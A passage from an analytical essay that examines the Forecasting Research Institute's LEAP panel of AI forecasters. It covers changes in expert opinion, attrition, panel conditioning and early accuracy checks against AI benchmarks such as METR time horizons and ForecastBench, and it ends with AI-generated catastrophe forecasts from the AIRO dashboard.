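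There are good reasons to think opinion really changed. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had appeared between the two surveys. The 2023 survey drew on authors from six conferences and journals instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found this had no notable effect on opinion. They asked half the respondents for the chance of success by given years, a format that tends to produce later dates. Even that half gave an average wait of 34 years, shorter than the 37 years for both formats combined in 2022.

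The change looks smaller on more concrete questions. Forecasts for 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys moved one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later.

The 13-year shift is now standard evidence that expectations have moved. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, cites it alongside prediction markets and models based on computing power, which have also moved towards earlier dates. Agreement between different methods makes a real shift more likely. LEAP's result is less dramatic, but it can rule out newcomers to the field as the cause, which a comparison of fresh samples cannot do.

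### Inconsistent answers

People rarely answer a hard question exactly the same way twice, even if they have learned nothing in between. A panelist might put 20% on level 9 one day and 30% the next.

If each answer to LEAP's question contained a random error with a standard deviation of 0.6 levels, the difference between a person's two answers would have a standard deviation of about 0.85 levels. Such errors alone would produce nearly all of the movement FRI found, so we can't assume that the 26% who moved by more than a level had changed their minds. The average is more reliable, because upward and downward errors mostly cancel in a group of 211 people.

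Random errors can also mislead anyone who sorts panelists by their first answers. People with very high first answers include some whose errors happened to be upward, and their second answers will tend to be lower. People with very low first answers will tend to rise. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If the group average and the spread stay the same, the expected second answer is:

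average + r × (first answer − average)

Given an average of 7.86 and a correlation of 0.75, panelists who first answered 9.5 would average about 9.1 the second time, and those who first answered 6 would average about 6.5. An analyst might conclude that enthusiasts had lowered their expectations and skeptics had raised theirs, when both groups had only answered inconsistently.

Regression to the mean doesn't explain why the superforecasters, who started below the experts, rose more. It affects people selected because of their first answers, whereas FRI chose the superforecasters for their earlier accuracy, before they answered anything about AI's impact. Random errors therefore wouldn't be expected to move their average towards that of the experts.

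### The people who left

Many of the experts who answered in summer 2025 did not answer again nine months later. FRI has not published a full record of attrition, but readers can piece together a partial one from its reports.

| Survey | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1, summer 2025 | 339 to 360 | Up to 60 | Up to about 1,400 |
| Wave 2, August to September 2025 | 277 | 58 | 1,022 |
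| Wave 3, autumn 2025 | About 263 | About 56 | About 983 |
| Economic survey, February to March 2026 | 231 | 55 | 706 |
| Wave 8, April to May 2026 | At least 211 | 53 | Not given |

The Wave 1 figure for experts is a range because the published total of 339 conflicts with the reported 23% fall from Wave 1 to Wave 2. The decline was slower after that. Some people skip a survey and come back, so the counts do not show exactly how many have left for good.

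The remaining experts came from much the same mix of professions. The Forecasting Research Institute counted 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 154 industry and policy experts in Wave 2. The economic survey had 51 computer scientists, 54 economists and 126 industry and policy experts. Economists were slightly more likely to stay than the others. The mix of opinions within each profession could still have changed as people left.

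About 60% of the experts from Wave 1 were among the matched respondents in Wave 8, compared with nearly 90% of the superforecasters. If the missing experts' views did not change, the average rise across all Wave 1 experts was about 0.12, rather than the 0.20 found among the matched experts. To cancel the rise completely, the missing experts would need to have lowered their forecasts by about 0.3 on average. A fall that large seems unlikely, since all three groups that FRI could follow moved up.

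FRI could test for bias with data it already has by publishing separate Wave 1 averages for the experts who later left and those who stayed. A large difference would show that attrition had changed the balance of opinion on the panel. Similar averages would be encouraging but would not prove that the two groups' views later changed at the same rate.

### Learning from the survey

By Wave 8, a panelist who hadn't missed a survey had already completed seven about AI. Judging by the median completion times in the first three waves, those seven took an expert about five hours, a superforecaster about ten and a half, and a member of the public about three and a half. Answering the surveys may itself have changed panelists' views, an effect called panel conditioning.

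The results fit this suspicion rather well. Superforecasters spent the most time on the surveys and changed their answers the most, while the public spent the least time and changed the least. Superforecasters also didn't necessarily know much about AI beforehand, so they may have had more to learn than the experts. But people who put more effort into a survey probably also follow the news more closely, which would produce the same pattern.

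*Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* (Amaya, Hatley and Lau, 2021) reports a more direct test of panel conditioning, which the Pew Research Center ran on its American Trends Panel. After a November 2019 survey about news, Pew asked 1,000 randomly chosen panelists nothing more on the subject until August 2020, while it invited the other 10,855 to six more surveys about news and media. That August, both groups and a set of new recruits answered some of the original questions.

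Among panelists Pew had left alone, 57% said they followed government and public affairs "most of the time", compared with 50% of those it had asked often. Repeated questions seemed to lower the figure gradually. On another question, answers seemed to change soon after people joined. Among new recruits, 24% said they discussed politics nearly every day, compared with 18% of the existing panelists Pew had left alone, and the two existing groups did not differ significantly.

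The researchers had been more worried about the opposite effect, that surveys about politics would make people more interested in it. They think the figures were most likely lower because panelists became more honest as they came to trust Pew, though they acknowledge that tired or hurried panelists could produce the same result.

Pew also compared panelists who had joined in different years. Most differences were not significant, but newly recruited panelists were consistently less likely to be registered to vote, typically by four to seven percentage points. Joining the panel may have prompted some people to register. Records of who voted showed no lasting effect on turnout, and Amaya and colleagues concluded that conditioning added little error to Pew's results.

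That conclusion is only partly reassuring for LEAP. FRI always asks about AI, whereas Pew changes the subject from one survey to the next. Pew also asked about habits and political loyalties, which people can report without much thought, while FRI's panelists must work out a forecast. Even in Pew's panel, two of the figures differed by six or seven points depending on how long people had belonged or how often they had answered. Such an effect could account for much of a change as small as LEAP's.

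Conditioning might well improve the forecasts, because someone who has spent ten hours considering AI's effects probably gives a better answer than someone facing the question for the first time. But the panel would then become less representative of other experts, and FRI could mistake the effect of its own surveys for a change in expert opinion.

### New experts and missing months

Even a panel with no attrition or conditioning would describe only the experts of 2025, because FRI built its sampling frame at the start. Suppose that by 2028 a fifth of the people whom policymakers would consult are newcomers with an average expected level of 8.8, while the original experts' average is still 8.06. The field's average would be about 8.2, but the panel would show no change. Fresh samples would detect the difference, though only a panel could show that the original experts' average had not changed.

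Two measurements also don't show when the experts' average rose between summer 2025 and spring 2026. It may have risen gradually, or it may have stayed at 7.86 until a burst of news shortly before Wave 8. It could even have climbed to 8.3 over the winter and then fallen back.

These histories lead to very different expectations. If the average kept rising by 0.20 every nine months, it would reach level 9 around the end of 2029. If experts had reacted to a single event, the average might stay near 8.06 or drift back down. Experts did have news to react to. METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its benchmark while Wave 8 was still open, and by Wave 9 the Forecasting Research Institute found panelists citing Anthropic's decision to withhold that model as a sign that AI had become dangerous.

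The question is about AI's impact by 2040, so in Wave 8 AI had nine months less to reach each level. If AI had made no progress in that time, forecasts should have fallen slightly. They rose, which suggests that panelists saw more progress than they had expected in 2025, or changed their minds about how much a given amount of progress would matter.

Panelists may also interpret the scale differently as AI becomes more familiar. Someone who starts using AI every day may find it easier to compare AI with electricity, even if none of their specific forecasts about jobs or science have changed. The rationales from both waves could show whether this happened, but FRI did not analyze them in its summary of the repeated question.

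### What FRI has repeated since

As of early December 2026, the Technological Richter Scale question appears to be the only one for which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has published how the same respondents' answers changed. FRI reported no repeated questions in its summaries of Waves 9 and 10.

Some questions are near repeats. In the economic survey of February 2026, the median LEAP expert expected the US economy to grow by 5% a year in 2050 if AI progress had been rapid. In Wave 10, the median expert also gave 5% for 2050 under rapid progress, but for advanced economies as a whole. Despite the matching figures, experts could have become more optimistic about growth between the two surveys if they expected other advanced economies to grow more slowly than the United States.

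One-time questions let FRI cover far more subjects than it could revisit every year. But only recurring questions measure change directly, and a yearly question can produce just three or four measurements over a three-year panel.

FRI could learn more about when experts' answers change by dividing the experts at random into three groups and asking a different group the Technological Richter Scale question every four months. Each person would still answer once a year, but FRI would have three readings a year and could compare each one with the same people's answers from Wave 1. With about 70 experts in a group, the standard error of the average change would be around 0.10, which is too large to detect small movements but small enough to distinguish a steady rise from a sudden jump of half a level.

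### Testing the panel itself

FRI could estimate how much of the movement is random by asking a random group of panelists the same question again after two or three weeks without major AI news. Suppose the changes over that period had a standard deviation of 0.70, compared with 0.87 over nine months. Subtracting the variances (0.76 − 0.49) leaves 0.27, so real differences in how much people changed their minds would have a standard deviation of about 0.52. Some panelists would remember their earlier answers and repeat them, which would make the random part look too small. If panelists saw their Wave 1 forecasts when they answered in Wave 8, that could have had a similar effect, but FRI doesn't mention in its summary whether they did.

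FRI could measure conditioning by recruiting a fresh comparison sample. If new recruits from the original 2025 list gave much lower answers than the existing panelists, the likely reason would be attrition or conditioning. A second group, drawn from an updated list, would show whether newcomers to the field think differently. Pew has added new panelists about once a year, so it already had a comparison group.

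However, new experts are hard to recruit. At the original response rate of 7%, FRI would have to invite about 1,400 people to recruit 100. With a spread of 1.2 levels, comparing those 100 with the 211 matched experts would reliably detect only differences well above the 0.20 rise. Even for a gap of 0.20 to be statistically significant, FRI would need about 400 new experts and more than 5,700 invitations, but its full sampling frame had only 4,013 names.

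Pew's experiment suggests a cheaper approach that needs no new recruits. FRI could randomly excuse half of its experts from several waves, then ask everyone the repeated question and compare how much each half's answers had changed. Because both halves would have earlier answers, the comparison would keep most of the precision of matching. With about 105 experts in each half, the standard error would be around 0.12, slightly lower than with 100 new recruits. However, FRI would collect only half as many expert forecasts in the waves that the excused experts missed.

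## Early tests of accuracy

We can now begin to check how accurate some of LEAP's forecasts were. On FrontierMath, the best score at the end of 2025 was almost ten points higher than the median expert's forecast. Three later waves also included forecasts about AI's abilities that we can check, at least provisionally.

| Question | Asked in | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
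| Best score on hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems in 2026 | Wave 4 | 14% | Not in FRI's summary | Not in FRI's summary | At least 33% |
| Year AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | Wave 5 | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 | Probably level in July 2026 |
| METR's longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Wave 8 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | At least 3.1 hours |

### Hard coding problems

LiveCodeBench Pro is a test of difficult programming problems. In November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on its hard section to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published its summary of the wave, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%. FRI counts the highest score so far, so the 2026 result can't fall below 33%, even if models do worse on later sets of problems.

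As a reader pointed out under FRI's post, the result depends on a hard section of only 15 problems. The previous leaders had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The median expert's forecast of 14% amounts to about two, so it was off by about three problems. Chance may explain part of that gap. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve at least five of 15 about 5% of the time, and the record is the best score among many models, which favors lucky results. The reader also noted that the earlier leaders had solved three different problems between them. By that measure, the advance was from three to five rather than from one to five.

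Some panelists expected much faster progress than the median expert did. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030.

### METR's time horizon

METR fits a curve relating a model's success rate to the time each task takes a human expert. The model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts an 80% chance of success. On 8 May, while Wave 8 was still open, the record rose from 1.5 hours to 3 hours and 6 minutes, passing the public's median forecast for the end of the year. The new record was 18 minutes below the experts' median forecast and 24 minutes below the superforecasters'.

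All three medians were close to what the past trend implied. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that time horizons at 50% success doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. If the 80% horizon doubled every seven months, it would grow from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of December (1.5 × 2^(8.4/7)). Starting from the May record, it would reach about 6.7 hours at the same pace.

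FRI does not appear to have updated the figure since May. But the question asks for the longest horizon reached in 2026, so the answer should not be lower than that figure unless METR revises its estimates. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

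Another question from the same wave may soon provide a clearer test. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when a model would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. Growing from 3.4 hours to eight takes only about 1.2 doublings, so the experts' medians imply that horizons will double every seven months until the end of 2026 and then about every three years. The two medians may come from different people, so perhaps no single expert expected such an abrupt slowdown. If horizons keep doubling every seven months, a model will reach eight hours in early 2027.

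METR's staff have trouble with these forecasts too. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works there, predicted that the 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from five for a model released two and a half months earlier, and Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours. Intervals are this wide because even the enlarged set of tasks contains relatively few that the newest models can't do, as METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges.

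The tasks' human completion times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting people's failed attempts would raise the estimated horizons by 28–47%. If the same correction applied to the May record, the record would be between 4.0 and 4.6 hours, above all three groups' medians. A systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

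Forecasters who extrapolate the doublings also assume that each doubling is about equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption with data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of task length. Some of the early growth in time horizons was therefore easier than it looked. LEAP's forecasts all concern longer tasks, where the assumption holds better.

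FRI can still resolve the question despite these problems, because it will score panelists against METR's published figure, but the problems limit what the scores can show. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may take some time to measure a new model or may never measure it, so panelists were partly predicting which models METR would measure and when.

### The ForecastBench dispute

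FRI runs ForecastBench, a test of how well AI systems predict real events. Some questions come from prediction markets, and FRI generates others from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts. Epoch AI notes that the systems can't have learned the outcomes in training, because nobody knows the outcomes when the systems answer. FRI compares the systems' accuracy with that of superforecasters who answered an earlier set of questions in 2024.

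In Wave 5, FRI asked panelists when an AI system would beat the superforecasters' score. The superforecasters gave the earliest median date, 2028, and FRI's blog post called them "the most bullish group" on this kind of progress. Good Judgment objected that the post had left out an important passage from the full report. According to that passage, many panelists thought AI did well on questions with plenty of data but struggled with geopolitical ones. Others thought the test favored AI because the human score was fixed in 2024, many questions relied heavily on data, and AI developers could make many attempts.

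One panelist predicted that, with enough attempts, some system would beat the score by luck. For example, if 20 systems were slightly worse than the superforecasters, and each had an independent 5% chance of finishing ahead of them, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

FRI was right about the dates, and Good Judgment was right that an early date doesn't necessarily show much confidence in AI. A superforecaster could answer 2028 because the test seemed easy to beat, though at least one expected the last improvements to be "brutally hard". Both organizations have a stake in the dispute, since Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and FRI benefits from attention to its benchmark. FRI could have avoided much of the dispute by also asking when AI would beat a team of superforecasters working on the same new questions at the same time.

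In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi AI's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions, which no AI model had done before.

A system that is statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters may still differ from them in accuracy. For Cassi AI's system the p-value was 0.41, so if it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear by chance 41% of the time. For the other systems the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16, which is stronger, though still weak, evidence of a real difference. FRI also cautioned that the comparison becomes less reliable as the 2024 forecasts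 get older. People and AI systems have answered different questions, so FRI has to adjust the scores for how hard each set was. It planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in the fall of 2026.

In reply, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argued that the superforecasters in the 2024 exercise had mostly worked alone and rarely updated their answers. They usually discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives. Good Judgment also suspected that AI systems copy prediction markets. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* cites FRI's own finding that GPT-4.5 gave the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions where it had seen that price.

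Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, compared ForecastBench's entrants with the market prices they had received. Of the entrants with enough settled market questions to test, 442 did worse than repeating the price. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found none that did better. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, so their near tie on market questions may mean only that both stayed close to a good price.

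Other contests suggest that AI has gained on human forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters beat bots in four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, though one of the four gaps was not statistically significant. By November 2026, specialized AI systems equaled or beat top humans on ordinary forecasting questions, according to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), which cites ForecastBench and a contest on the website Metaculus.

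FRI's July results are closer to parity than to a clear AI lead, so they may not settle the Wave 5 question, which asked when AI would win. But they make the forecasts of 2030 and 2033 look late. A simple trend line did better than any of the three groups. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) extrapolated past scores and projected parity for late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

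### When many misses count as one

These forecasts and those on FrontierMath and the Millennium Prize Problems are closely related tests, as the two Millennium proofs were, because a better general model usually writes better code, solves more mathematics problems and makes better forecasts. Treating them as separate failures could therefore overstate the evidence against the panel's accuracy.

We can estimate how much this matters. Suppose each of n forecasts has an error with variance σ², and the errors on any two questions have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error is

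σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

With independent errors, the variance would be σ²/n. Related questions therefore provide as much information about the average error as a smaller number of independent ones:

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Thirty benchmarks with a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to 1.4 independent questions. Adding more benchmarks hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/0.7, or 1.43.

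The same problem affects how strongly we should conclude that the experts are biased. Suppose a year of surprisingly fast progress has an 80% chance of happening if experts habitually underestimate AI and a 20% chance if they don't. One such year favors habitual underestimation by four to one. If 30 benchmarks all rise for the same reason, the evidence is still four to one. An analyst who treated them as independent would multiply 30 fours together and get more than a billion billion to one.

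Forecasting errors on different benchmarks are not perfectly correlated. Epoch AI found that the median forecasts in AI Digest's survey about progress during 2025 were about right for two benchmarks and fairly close for two more, but 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. Some respondents had ignored the existing trend, and others had expected companies to be reluctant to publish high scores. Those mistakes were specific to Cybench, so each additional benchmark adds some information about accuracy, but much less than an independent test would.

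Misses in different periods are more informative than misses in the same period. People surveyed in 2022 underestimated AI progress over the next three years, and LEAP's panelists underestimated it in 2025 and 2026. This pattern is worrying, but it covers only two periods. If a group's medians were equally likely to be too high or too low in each period, they would be too low in both a quarter of the time.

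Alexander says that leading forecasters have underestimated AI every year, but that some specialists don't think there is a problem. To find out whether there is one, FRI needs outcomes that depend less on test scores. Several Wave 4 forecasts will help, because panelists also predicted technology companies' hiring and valuations for the end of 2026, and they could be right about these even if they were wrong about coding tests. The median expert expected people with up to a year of experience to make up about 7% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies. For the leading AI companies' valuation per employee, the experts' median 25th percentile forecast was $13 million and their median 75th percentile forecast was $21 million.

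### Can short-run accuracy identify the best long-run forecasters?

FRI plans to judge distant forecasts by how accurate the same forecasters are in the near term. As part of this plan, its post on Wave 4 said it looked forward to finding the panelists who had been most accurate about coding and seeing what they believed about other topics. If they expected AGI much earlier than 2050, the median expert's forecast, policymakers might plan for an earlier arrival, for example.

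The best available evidence on this approach comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics made forecasts and tried to persuade one another, with rewards for accuracy and for good arguments. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined the 38 of the 172 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025.

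Both groups underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
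| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the specialists' $3.50. Machines removed about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the specialists. The specialists were more optimistic about technology than the superforecasters, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

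Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the differences were not statistically significant. A comparison group of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants still failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Many of the questions favored those rules because they concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but even it did not beat the trend rule. LEAP's median forecasts on METR's benchmark were also close to the trend, which still looks too slow.

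FRI then compared participants' accuracy on near-term questions with their estimates of existential and other long-term risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The tournament leaves open whether short-run skill is useful for judging long-run forecasts, and nobody has yet shown the link on which the plan depends. A score based on 38 questions contains a lot of luck, which makes any correlation look weaker. If the true correlation between skill and beliefs about risk were 0.3, but skill explained only 20% of the variation in scores, the expected correlation between scores and beliefs would be 0.3 × √0.2, or about 0.13. With 169 people the standard error is about 0.08, so FRI could easily have missed a relationship of that size.

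A strong correlation could be just as misleading. Suppose a panel's members have no forecasting skill, but half expect fast progress on everything to do with AI and half expect slow progress. If AI then has a fast year, the members who expected fast progress will get the best scores, and they will also give the earliest dates for AGI. FRI would find that its most accurate panelists expect AGI soon, but only because AI had a fast year. After a slow year, it would find that its most accurate panelists expect AGI later.

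FRI can reduce this danger by comparing panelists who were equally optimistic overall. Suppose two people both expected scores to double on average, but one correctly predicted that mathematics would improve faster than robotics. That person would have shown some knowledge that general optimism can't explain. FRI could also check whether outcomes fall between each panelist's 25% and 75% quantiles about half the time, though this test is also slow because the questions are related.

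### What LEAP does differently

Participants in the tournament didn't all answer the same questions, so a high score could partly reflect easier questions rather than skill. LEAP's panelists answer nearly every question in the surveys they complete, which makes their scores easier to compare.

The tournament also had teams and debates. Discussion can spread good information, but it also makes forecasts more alike, so FRI can't easily tell who had the insight and who was persuaded by it. LEAP's panelists answer alone. This may make their forecasts somewhat less accurate, since Good Judgment cites randomized research in which teams consistently did better than individuals. Separate answers are probably worth that loss for measuring what each expert believes and how those beliefs change.

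As of early December 2026, FRI appears not to have published accuracy scores for LEAP's experts, superforecasters or public. Comparing the groups' median forecasts on a few questions is a poor substitute. If METR's figure ends the year at 6.7 hours, the pinball losses on the median forecasts will be 1.60 for superforecasters, 1.65 for experts and 1.85 for the public. The gap between superforecasters and experts would come from a six-minute difference in their forecasts, which is too small to justify ranking one group above the other.

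When FRI publishes accuracy scores, it should compare each group with the other groups and with the two simple rules from the tournament. It should also report results for AI benchmarks separately from those for slower outcomes such as hiring and electricity use. Otherwise the benchmark questions could determine the overall ranking just because there are many of them.

### What AI forecasters can add

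In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that shows AI models' estimates of the chance of various disasters (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). At launch it used GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each model searches the web, reads sources and gives probabilities with a short explanation, and AIRO reports the median of the four. FRI asked LEAP's experts similar questions in Wave 9.

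| Event | AIRO, September 2026 | LEAP experts, May to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| The same, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| The same, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Any catastrophe kills at least 10% of people by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| The same, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The main advantages of AI forecasters are speed and freedom from fatigue. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the models produce forecasts every week and can cover many outcomes and dates. A weekly series could show when forecasts changed, which LEAP's two measurements nine months apart could not.

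AI models also make it easier to study the questions themselves. A model can answer the same question 100 times in separate sessions with no memory of its earlier answers, so FRI could measure random variation directly. It could then change the baseline or a few words and see how much the answers differed. Experts might not react to the wording in the same way, but these trials could help FRI find confusing questions before sending them to several hundred people.

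AIRO also estimates how risk depends on AI's progress. In one set of forecasts, when each model assumed that AI would advance faster over the next six months than the model had predicted, its estimated chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. A human panel would take far too long to make hundreds of such conditional forecasts. But according to Alexander, FRI found about a year earlier that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and the experts Alexander consulted thought the models were still behind top superforecasters.

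The models' record on short-term questions doesn't show that their estimates for 2050 are right. FRI cites ForecastBench as some reason to trust them, but this assumes that forecasters who are accurate in the short run also have better long-run judgment, which the 2022 tournament failed to support for people. The models may also share the human forecasters' mistakes about AI. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

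The four models' forecasts aren't independent of one another. OpenAI made two of the models and Anthropic made the other two. All four have access to much of the same news, and their searches may turn up LEAP's published forecasts. Even so, their estimates of the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

FRI uses the models that score highest on an index of AI capabilities, so AIRO's lineup will change as companies release new models. The median could then rise even if no model changed its estimate, as can happen in a survey that draws a new sample each time. FRI could measure this effect by continuing to question the old models alongside the new ones.

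A human panel is still needed to find out whether the experts governments consult are changing their minds. Experts may know things that have never appeared online. LEAP also needs its own panelists to vote on questions such as whether AGI exists.

Testing the accuracy of either kind of forecaster requires questions that will have answers soon. In Wave 9, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked for the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster said 70%. Harm on that scale could happen within a few years, whereas questions about a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity are no use for measuring accuracy. FRI could put the same short-term questions to its panelists and to AI models in the same week, before publishing either group's answers, and compare their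 accuracy.
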